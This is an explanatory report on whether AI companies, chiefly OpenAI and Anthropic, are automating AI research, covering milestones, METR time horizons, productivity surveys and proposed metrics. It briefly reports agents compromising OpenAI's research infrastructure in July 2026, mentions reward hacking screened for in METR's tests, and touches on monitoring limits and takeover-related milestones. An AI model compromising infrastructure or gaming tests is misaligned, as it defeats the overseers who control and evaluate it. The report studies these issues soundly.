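Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI itself had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. It also pointed out that the definition covers only well-defined tasks, done under a person's direction, that take days instead of months. Fortune (2026) similarly reported that OpenAI had met the goal by its own metrics.

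OpenAI's claim could be right even though the company graded its own work. Only OpenAI has the complete records, and it published several facts that weaken its case, such as the number of interventions and the growth in compute. The more serious problem is that the definition of a research intern is easy to satisfy. It sets no success rate and no limit on how often a person may step in, and doesn't specify what share of the tasks must be long. A system that completed a few three-day tasks with frequent correction could qualify. OpenAI's claim is probably true by that standard, although its published success rates don't demonstrate it for tasks of that length.

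Whether the company kept its promise also depends on which version of the promise one uses.

| Date and source | The intern (September 2026) | The researcher (March 2028) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Altman | An "intern-level AI research assistant" | A "legitimate AI researcher" |
| October 2025, Pachocki's plan | Speeds up researchers considerably by using a great deal of compute | Completes large research projects independently |
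| March 2026, S5 Labs | Handles specific research problems from start to finish by itself | A group of agents that makes discoveries without human intervention |
| September 2026, OpenAI | Carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, some of them a few days long | Works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment |

Altman's phrase from the livestream fits the later definition well enough, since interns usually work on assigned problems and get corrected. Pachocki's plan is harder to check, because he promised a considerable speed-up for researchers and OpenAI has not reported how much faster they get research done. In September the company wrote only that its findings were consistent with a widespread internal impression that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" the work, and that overall progress would probably not speed up as much as its figures for code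 and agent use. The system S5 Labs expected in March, which would solve problems by itself from start to finish, is clearly more than OpenAI showed.

### What is due in March 2028

OpenAI says it is making "strong progress" toward the automated AI researcher. Its descriptions suggest that this system would take on larger projects than the intern, whose tasks last up to a few days, need less direction, and help decide what to investigate. Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*, summarizing Fortune, says the 2028 system would generate research questions as well as conduct experiments. Proposing questions takes a good deal of research taste, which an intern can mostly do without because someone else has chosen the question.

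OpenAI has changed its wording for this goal too. In October 2025 it described a system that would complete projects independently, but in September 2026 it described one that "can work under human supervision." These descriptions could both fit a system that works alone after people approve a project and before they check the results. But the later wording would also fit a system at level 4 of Epoch AI's scale, which does most of a task from a high-level request while a person corrects it along the way.

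Neither version amounts to the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher, which would make all human researchers unnecessary. OpenAI's system could complete large projects and still be far worse than the best human researchers. The company also has not said how large a project has to be, how often the system must succeed, or who will judge whether its research was worth doing. If it again supplies these details only when it announces the result, there will be a higher-stakes repeat of the dispute over the intern.

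In the November report, researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop," meaning plentiful output of poor quality. They credited people with the sample of ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said Codex had helped to produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. These insights were about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These are the impressions of a few insiders, and helping with an insight is much less than running a project. Still, they concern the skill that the 2028 goal depends on most, and they suggest that agents had begun to contribute to it within a single generation of models.

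OpenAI writes that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement with systems that remain aligned. It doesn't assume that safety research will keep pace with capabilities, and it notes that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published nine days after the livestream, had already raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. On the day of the intern announcement, Pachocki published an essay, *An Alien Mind*. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the essay argues that no company has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling its models at full speed. The article also pointed out that this sat awkwardly beside a report on how much faster OpenAI's research had become.

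OpenAI promises to slow or stop its work if it finds a risk it cannot guard against, and it paused or restricted some work in the summer of 2026. On July 20, it shut down a training service after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well, on the latest models it meant to release. Further restrictions followed in August, after early signs that Astra might have hacking abilities that count as critical under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks.

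In the week after the August restrictions, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17%. The other models had been using more chips to begin with, so the increase made up about 85% of the loss. A company can hold back its most dangerous model in this way and still do nearly as much research overall, and some of the work on other models may also bring an automated researcher closer. In its September report, OpenAI gave both the March 2028 date and the promise to stop if necessary, but it did not specify what it would have to know about alignment before building the system on schedule.

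## Why single out AI research instead of science as a whole?

When Pachocki presented the research intern in October 2025, its purpose sounded broader than AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reported that the system was meant to "significantly accelerate human scientific research." Eleven months later, all of OpenAI's evidence came from its own research organization, which builds AI.

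The case for singling out AI research is that better AI can speed up the search for still better AI, the work happens on computers, a few companies keep detailed records of it, and a narrow goal with a date should be harder to fudge than a vague one. Most people would probably still care more about a system that sped up medicine.

### Feedback

The statistician I. J. Good made the oldest of these arguments in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion." Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, later described the process as "cognitive reinvestment," meaning that the products of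 thinking are used to increase the ability to think.

Good's definition is broader than the argument needs. A machine that was hopeless at law and poetry could still start the process if it was good enough at designing AI, so a milestone can focus on that one job. According to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good also thought that machines had the advantage in routine calculation and people in imagination. This resembles the distinction people now draw between coding and research taste.

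To see the effect of feedback, suppose an AI company takes twelve months to develop its first model, and each model makes work on the next one 20% faster. The fifth model then takes less than six months, and all five take about 43 months instead of 60. A chemistry company that gets a single 20% speed-up from AI finishes five twelve-month projects in 50 months, and its sixth project goes no faster than its fifth. Chemistry can also help AI, for example through a better material for chips, but a factory has to make the chips first. Whether the 20% would hold, shrink or grow from one model to the next is disputed.

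There is some evidence that this feedback has begun. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Most of this still came from AI helping people. The feedback therefore starts long before AI can do the whole job, and a company may not see a sudden change when it reaches that milestone.

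Anthropic also expects that a system able to automate AI research would have skills that carry over to the rest of science. If so, automating AI research would be a step toward automating chemistry, but this is a prediction by a company that builds such systems. Even then, clinical trials and factories would not run any faster.

### Work that happens on computers

A drug researcher with a promising idea has to make the compound, test it in cells and animals, and then wait years for clinical trials. An AI researcher tests an idea by writing code, running it on chips, and reading the numerical results. An AI agent can take part in every one of these steps without a robot or a laboratory.

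AI research also faces few institutional barriers. Cotra points out on Planned Obsolescence that the AI industry is lightly regulated and quick to adopt new technology. She doubts that rules, habits or physical obstacles would delay automation there by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work. Her forecast covers chip manufacturing as well as research, so it should hold more easily for research alone.

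Cotra herself proposes a much more physical milestone, a self-sufficient population of AI systems. If every human died, these systems could keep the power on, mine quartz, make chips and go on copying themselves indefinitely. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach this milestone within ten years. It relates more directly to the danger she studies, AI taking over the world, but it would require robots throughout the supply chain, while a company could automate its research without any robots.

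However, AI research isn't the only research that can be done on a computer. Mathematicians need even less equipment, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* looked for tests that are clear, tied to real abilities and hard to pass by a trick. Only two candidates seemed to meet every requirement: acing the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. Neither would show that AI was getting better at improving AI. Being digital is a reason to expect AI research to be automated early, but only the feedback argument explains why anyone should watch it more closely than other digital work.

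### Records and scores

Nobody could measure how much of the world's science AI does, because the work is spread over countless laboratories that keep different records, or none. The most advanced AI research happens in a few companies, whose systems automatically record code changes, experiments and chip use. For this reason, Chan and colleagues rate several measures of automation as fairly easy to compile. Companies already keep staff records, track compute to plan large training runs, and add up research spending for their tax returns.

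Many results in AI research also come with a score, while few results in biology can be graded in an afternoon. For example, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The grade depends mostly on how long the code takes to run.

The concentration of AI research also makes it easier for outsiders to study. METR's team could form a view of a leading AI company after about 15 staff interviews and a few months with its data, while a comparable study of chemistry is hard to imagine.

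The answer was still imprecise. METR's main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the figure could be from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica notes. If the milestone were "AI progress has doubled in speed," the same data could put Anthropic well past it or well short of it.

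### A date instead of a definition

During the October 2025 livestream, someone asked Altman when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. He replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded," according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. He preferred to aim for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 and "define what that means rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI."

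Well-informed people can apply the same definition of AGI to the same system and reach opposite conclusions. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, basically met that definition. Cotra disagreed, noting among other things that the model couldn't yet run a vending machine at a profit.

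Setting a date at least gives people a time to check whether a milestone has been met. Reporters asked about the research intern in September 2026, and OpenAI published data that it might otherwise have kept private. But Altman had set the date and left the definition for later. TechRadar described the intern as ChatGPT with added functions, able to read a paper, compare it with other work and point out what needed improving, while OpenAI eventually assessed the coding agents its own researchers use. Two people who had bet on the intern in 2025 could have disagreed about who had won, just as they could have over AGI.

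Cotra proposes describing an ability by its consequences, because people interpret phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" very differently. The Automated Coder milestone does this well, since it describes a choice that a company would make. The phrase "a legitimate AI researcher" is only slightly better than "AGI" in this respect.

### Tests nobody will run

The most clearly defined milestones tend to depend on experiments that no company will run. To find out whether it had an Automated Coder, a company would have to send its engineers home for months while its competitors kept working. Switching off the AI for a day would be easier but would reveal little, since people would put off some tasks and catch up on others.

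Cotra expects an ambiguous period before anyone can tell whether AI systems are self-sufficient. People would still be doing a few tasks, and it would be unclear how hard they were to replace. AI companies will probably face a similar ambiguity with their researchers. Those who remain might be essential, or the company might not have got around to doing without them.

### Ninety percent of what?

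A milestone defined as a percentage of tasks automated can be met without mass dismissals, but the tasks keep changing. Second Thoughts calls such milestones "self-polluting" and gives the example of open-source software, whose developers keep public lists of bugs to fix and features to add. If we measured AI by the share of these requests it could handle, the score would stay near zero however good AI became, because people would use each new AI to clear the requests it could handle, leaving only those it couldn't.

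AI research has the same problem. Suppose a team's work consists of 100 equal tasks, AI takes over 90 of them, and the staff use the time saved to do 90 new tasks that AI can't do. AI has automated 90% of the old list but only 47% of the new one (90 of 190 tasks). OpenAI expects this kind of shift, with its researchers spending more and more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

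New work can also raise the share of work done by AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's systems, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic lists this among the work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Counting it as four years of automated labor would raise AI's share, even though AI hadn't taken over anything people were doing.

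A fixed list of tasks would help for a while. Second Thoughts considered this for open-source software and found it impractical, because solutions would leak into the models' training data and nobody can preserve the human maintainers who judge the work. It also suggested counting the requests that AI had completed without help, which gives a usable number, but only after the change has happened.

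### Evidence that stays inside the company

Anthropic has data that could settle some of these questions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared with it, which includes measurements from training, the compute used in each area, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

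Because of this secrecy, someone who looks only at released models can argue that Anthropic made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule that out. METR was more cautious, but also found that those models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

The public account can also sound more certain than the private one. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the company might plausibly be above it. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models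 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

Anthropic's February report also relied on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, most of which the public couldn't see. METR (2026) judged the report's survey results to be weak evidence, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed.

The feedback argument helps explain the secrecy. If better methods of automating research let a company pull ahead, details of how well those methods work are among the most valuable information it could give a competitor. Companies will therefore want to publish less about the milestone as it becomes more important.

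### What the scores leave out

People often replace a hard question with one that is easier to grade, and AI does unexpectedly well on the easier one. Computers learned to play chess without learning to reason in general. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, passed the bar exam while lacking skills that a lawyer needs. Second Thoughts contrasts these successes with self-driving cars, which were tested on the real job and whose progress repeatedly fell short of expectations.

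AI research has plenty of gradable tasks, so this is a serious danger. METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies only to well-specified tasks. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. That is a gain, but it doesn't show that they are choosing better ideas. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their personal speed-up at about twelvefold on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

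Chan and colleagues point out that if a single task still done by humans delays all the others, measures of automation could be high even though progress has hardly accelerated. If AI later took over that task, progress might speed up dramatically, but the measures would barely change.

### Fourteen proposed measures

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and recommend using them together, because each has weaknesses that others can make up for. Several of the metrics would help with the problems above.

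| Problem | Proposed metric | What it would add | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will remove the staff | Trials comparing AI alone, people alone, and both together | A small version of the missing experiment | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
| The mix of tasks changes | Researchers' time, recorded by software | Where people's hours go as AI takes over other work | Thinking away from the screen, and changes in company priorities |
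| The data are private | Compute use and capital share, reported confidentially or as industry totals | Figures that governments could follow over time | The public would still not see each company's data |
| Scores favor well-specified tasks | Surveys on AI's part in major decisions, such as launching a training run | Evidence about judgment | Answers are subjective, and staff may play down AI's role |

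The time records would come from software that sorts what is on a researcher's screen into categories such as debugging, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. If researchers steadily spent less time doing research themselves and more time directing and checking AI, that would be strong evidence of automation. This measure would not require defining what 100% of AI research consists of. Staff might reasonably object to the surveillance.

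Capital share is compute costs as a percentage of all spending on AI research. A company that spends $4 billion on compute and $1 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 80%. If it spends another $4 billion on compute to run agents that do its researchers' work, the share rises to 89%, but it would rise just as much if the company spent the money on a bigger training run and automated nothing. Telling these cases apart requires the metric for compute use, which separates training from running AI agents inside the company.

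Headcount could be a badly misleading measure, though it looks simpler. As long as some tasks need people, AI makes the people who do them more valuable, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before it could do without them.

Companies have published parts of this. OpenAI reports how its agents' output divides among the phases of research, which is similar to a time record but covers agents instead of people. It also released some figures on how it moved chips between models during its summer restrictions. Anthropic publishes test scores and staff estimates of productivity, both of which are on the list. But neither OpenAI's September report nor Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives researchers' time allocation or the capital share of spending. Omitting capital share is hard to justify on practical grounds, since Chan and colleagues rate it as highly feasible to calculate and only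 moderately sensitive.

Outsiders can estimate some of what AI companies don't disclose. Chan and colleagues cite work by Josh You of Epoch AI, who concluded from spending figures that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI says the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. Such a rule would need independent checks, because a company that fears government intervention has a reason to understate how much it has automated.

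### Which arguments hold

Feedback is the only one of the four reasons that would justify singling out AI research on its own. It doesn't require AI to match the best researchers first, and METR's findings suggest that a weaker form of it is already under way. Access is a good reason to expect early automation, but it applies equally to mathematics and much of software.

The argument from measurement is only partly right. AI research is far easier to measure than science as a whole, but the people best placed to measure it work for the AI companies, and their clearest numbers describe the tasks that are easiest to specify. Independent access like METR's could reduce the reliance on company insiders much sooner than it could correct the bias toward easily specified tasks.

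Accountability is the weakest argument so far for singling out AI research. OpenAI's earlier deadline forced it to say publicly whether it had met its goal, which no definition of AGI has done, but the company could decide afterward what the goal had meant. For the March 2028 deadline to work better, OpenAI would have to settle the remaining details before it knows whether it will meet the goal.

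## How much of the coding in AI research has AI taken over?

At Anthropic, AI writes most of the code, while engineers tell it what to build and check the results. It is hard to say how close this comes to an Automated Coder, because the evidence is mixed. The best models can finish test tasks that would take a person about a week, and Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they did in 2024. But a randomized trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, and the typical respondent to a 2026 survey thought AI had at most doubled the value of their work.

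### Tests against the clock

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. For the human times, METR mostly hires professionals with about five years' experience and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model attempts every task six times. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task.

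The people METR hires have never seen the project before, so their times are like those of a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who works on the same code every day might finish much sooner. A model with a one-week horizon therefore may not be able to do what an engineer who already knows the code does in a week.

A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, some of which the model may always pass or always fail. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so asking it to try again would often have been useless.

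| Model | METR's result published | Length of task, in human time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | April 2025 | About 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

METR changed its collection of tasks in January and November 2026, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The last figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information and adds that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found a doubling time of seven months.

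The growth surprised even people who follow it closely. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, or a work week. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that by March her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative.

### Why the highest scores are so uncertain

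METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, the two ends are more than 14 months of progress apart.

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. If a model still succeeds at 60% of the longest tasks, the point where its success rate falls to 50% lies beyond the data. The estimated horizon then depends on how steeply the fitted curve falls after the longest task, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can change it a lot. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. By May, METR was warning that any result above 16 hours was unreliable, which is why Claude Mythos Preview got only a lower bound.

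The human times for long tasks are uncertain too. METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how much such errors could matter, using code written almost entirely by AI. If the human times are all off by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's, horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That alone would put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. Including them makes the tasks look longer and raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

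The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the reanalysis. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possible bias that remains untested. If it did, those tasks look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

Multiplying the length of a task by ten doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. All the models in the table have time horizons above 30 minutes, so this effect can't explain their recent gains.

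METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Models did worse on those than on coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful.

### Eight times the code

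Claude wrote only a few percent of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebase before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By May 2026, Anthropic put Claude's share at more than 80%. This counts only lines that the company can trace to Claude, and some of the rest is auto-generated rather than written by people. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share of all code, including scripts and experiments, at 90% or more.

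In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount had been flat for four years before it began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it. It rose faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer.

Most of Claude's code therefore can't be replacing code that people used to write. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now, Claude writes at least 640 of them, but it could have taken over only 100. Some of the extra code does work that Anthropic says it would otherwise have skipped, such as clearing old backlogs. The company warns that line counts measure quantity over quality and that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. The gain in research is even smaller.

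Records of whether the code works are more useful. Anthropic has a Claude model judge each coding session, which counts as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate was 76% in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Changes in what people ask for can affect this rate, and one Anthropic model is grading another, but a 50-point rise is hard to explain by these factors alone.

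One of these problems began when a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days.

Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. But people couldn't review the code as fast as Claude wrote it. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

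*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the company's workforce, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Hiring more productive people is therefore unlikely to explain the rise alone. By August, agents working interactively with staff ran for six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote, so people have started building tools to keep track of the agents.

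Writing code is also different from leading the work. In September, Anthropic said that Claude leads 26% of its AI research, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). That is a large share for work that includes much more than coding, but it is far below the share of the code that Claude writes.

### A trial that found a slowdown

Unlike company records, a randomized trial can show how the same engineers would have done without AI. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterward they believed it had made them 20% faster.

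The models in that trial are long out of date, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. But the trial does show that test scores can be a poor guide to usefulness. The best models of the time could already do test tasks that took people about an hour, yet they slowed down programmers who knew their own code. The trial also showed that people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them, even right after doing the work.

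METR ran another trial in late 2025, but by then selection bias had become a new problem for such experiments. They randomly assign each task to be done with or without AI, so developers who rely heavily on AI may refuse to take part, and those who do take part may hold back tasks they would hate to do without it.

Suppose a developer has seven tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and three that each take ten hours without AI and one hour with it. AI cuts the total from 44 hours to 17, which makes the developer 2.6 times as fast. If the developer submits only the first seven tasks, the trial finds no speed-up.

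METR thinks the tasks in both of its trials probably fell between those people would choose without AI and those they would choose with it. The experiments also become more expensive as AI improves, because METR has to pay for the extra hours people spend working without it. METR has begun analyzing transcripts of agents' work as another way to estimate the time saved, but transcripts cover only the tasks people chose to give to an agent.

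### What researchers say about their own work

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, but finds it plausible that a good part of its technical staff does its main work several times faster.

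In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt complained that outsiders couldn't tell what the 4x figure meant. It might be only the uplift on people's current tasks, or a fourfold serial uplift, a much stronger claim equivalent to everyone doing everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

Greenblatt considered the stronger claim very unlikely. His own low-confidence guess was that AI was equivalent to a speed-up of about 1.55x across the whole job and 1.75x in research engineering alone. He suspected that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question would also give a number closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

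Anthropic's other statements made the poll's fourfold uplift harder to take literally. The company said the uplift would have to be roughly ten times larger to double the overall pace of its progress, which implies an uplift of about 40x. Greenblatt calculated that a true speed-up of about 5x would be enough. Either Anthropic was using a very different model of its own research or the people polled mostly gave a general impression. Greenblatt asked the company to publish the exact question and say how long people had spent answering it.

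METR was more careful about definitions in its survey. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers about AI's effect on both their speed and the value of their work. To measure value, it asked how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, their team would need in their place. The median answers on value ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, while the median on speed was 3.

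METR doubts even the lower numbers. Its own staff, who know how wrong people were in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR cold-emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

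Respondents' memories don't fit the trial well either. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 for March 2025, around the time that METR's developers were working more slowly with AI. The two groups were different people, and the respondents were estimating value rather than speed, but the mismatch is another reason to treat the later answers as upper estimates.

### Why the figures disagree

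Some of the disagreement arises because the estimates are for different dates. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 is for the spring of 2026. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interpreted METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's formula, with compute growing as usual, staff would have to work nearly four times as fast to achieve that. A number that looked too high in March might therefore have been about right by October. But METR's estimate is rough, and the nearly fourfold speed-up depends on it.

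The choice of tasks matters more. METR's tests mostly use tasks that suit AI, with clear instructions, no project history to learn, and results that a computer can grade. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, performance dropped substantially. Trials understate AI's contribution if participants hold back the tasks where it helps most. Company records count whatever staff chose to delegate to AI, including work that nobody would have done by hand.

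AI models can have much longer time horizons on tests than in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google, using an 80% success rate. It estimated that the best models had a test horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, 133 times the figure from OpenAI's own work and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real-world horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. For matched models, the test horizons were still 33 and 41 times as long.

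Naam extrapolated his test horizons from a general index of AI capability instead of measuring them directly, and he responds in his essay to the objection that some real tasks are impossible. That objection has some force at an 80% success rate. If nobody could do one request in ten, an agent would need to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it might manage that only on very short jobs. Impossible tasks affect a 50% threshold less. OpenAI's success rates for October, extrapolated slightly, would reach 50% on tasks of a little over two hours, which is still only about a twentieth of the work week that METR found for GPT-6 Astra.

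Part of the remaining gap may come from the estimates of how long tasks take people, since METR's contractors start without context and OpenAI has a model guess the times. But Epoch AI found a similar gap with a different method. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of test scores, met the standard the group expects of its employees.

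### Could a company do without its engineers?

An AI passes the Automated Coder test if a company would give up its engineers before giving up the AI. To apply the test, we need to know how much the engineers could produce without AI and how much the AI could produce without them. The surveys and records help with the first. If AI makes the engineers 1.75 times as productive, as Greenblatt guessed, they could produce 57% of the present output alone, and the AI would have to produce more than that alone to pass. If the factor is 4, the threshold falls to 25%.

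The Automated Coder milestone therefore gets easier to reach as AI becomes more helpful, even before AI can work alone. A company could reach it while its agents were still much less productive without engineers than with them.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much of the coding AI could do without engineers. Anthropic's 76% success rate comes from sessions in which an engineer chose the problem and could deal with the failures. Without engineers, agents would have to work out what each researcher's request required, review one another's changes and repair whatever broke. They could try again after many failures, but GPT-5's record suggests that a model fails at some tasks every time. If agents couldn't fix a fault in software that everyone depends on, most of the coding could stop until somebody else did.

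The people who use the agents don't seem to think the agents have reached this point. OpenAI's staff would typically trade 40% of their team for the best agents, which is well short of everyone. That question covered whole research teams, though, and people might trade away more of their engineers if it were about coding alone. The Automated Coder had probably not arrived by November 2026, but a company could be quite close without anyone outside knowing.

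The superhuman coder is much further away. Running 30 agents per engineer mostly requires enough chips, and Anthropic's agents already work six hours for every hour of human work. Making each agent 30 times as fast as the best engineer is harder. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. In the case of the crashing training jobs, Claude was perhaps 8 to 12 times as fast as an engineer would normally be, and Anthropic had picked that example to show what Claude could do.

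It is less clear how much further the task horizon has to grow. From one week, it would need fewer than three doublings to reach the six weeks Jurkovic requires, but about nine to reach Lifland's ten years.

A superhuman coder must also be good at every kind of coding in AI research, but according to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the complex work on inference software.

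## How well does AI do research without a human directing it?

AI agents now often outdo skilled researchers when people have already chosen the problem and a way to score the answers. Their record is mixed, and sometimes poor, when they must decide themselves which ideas are worth pursuing and when a result is good enough. The experiments that show this differ mainly in how much people settle in advance, ranging from tasks where the agent only has to make an existing program faster to one where it gets a research question and six days to write a paper.

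### Making a given program faster

In Anthropic's training-speed test, a model only has to speed up a small training program, and people have decided almost everything else in advance. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

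That doesn't make Mythos Preview 13 times as good as a person, because Anthropic gives no figure for how far someone would get in a week, and the possible speed-up depends on how wasteful the original program is. Removing all the waste makes a program 50 times as fast if it spent 98% of its time on unnecessary work, but only twice as fast if it spent half. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from the programs that train Anthropic's main models, and the company warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speed-up. Comparing models is more useful, because they all start from the same program.

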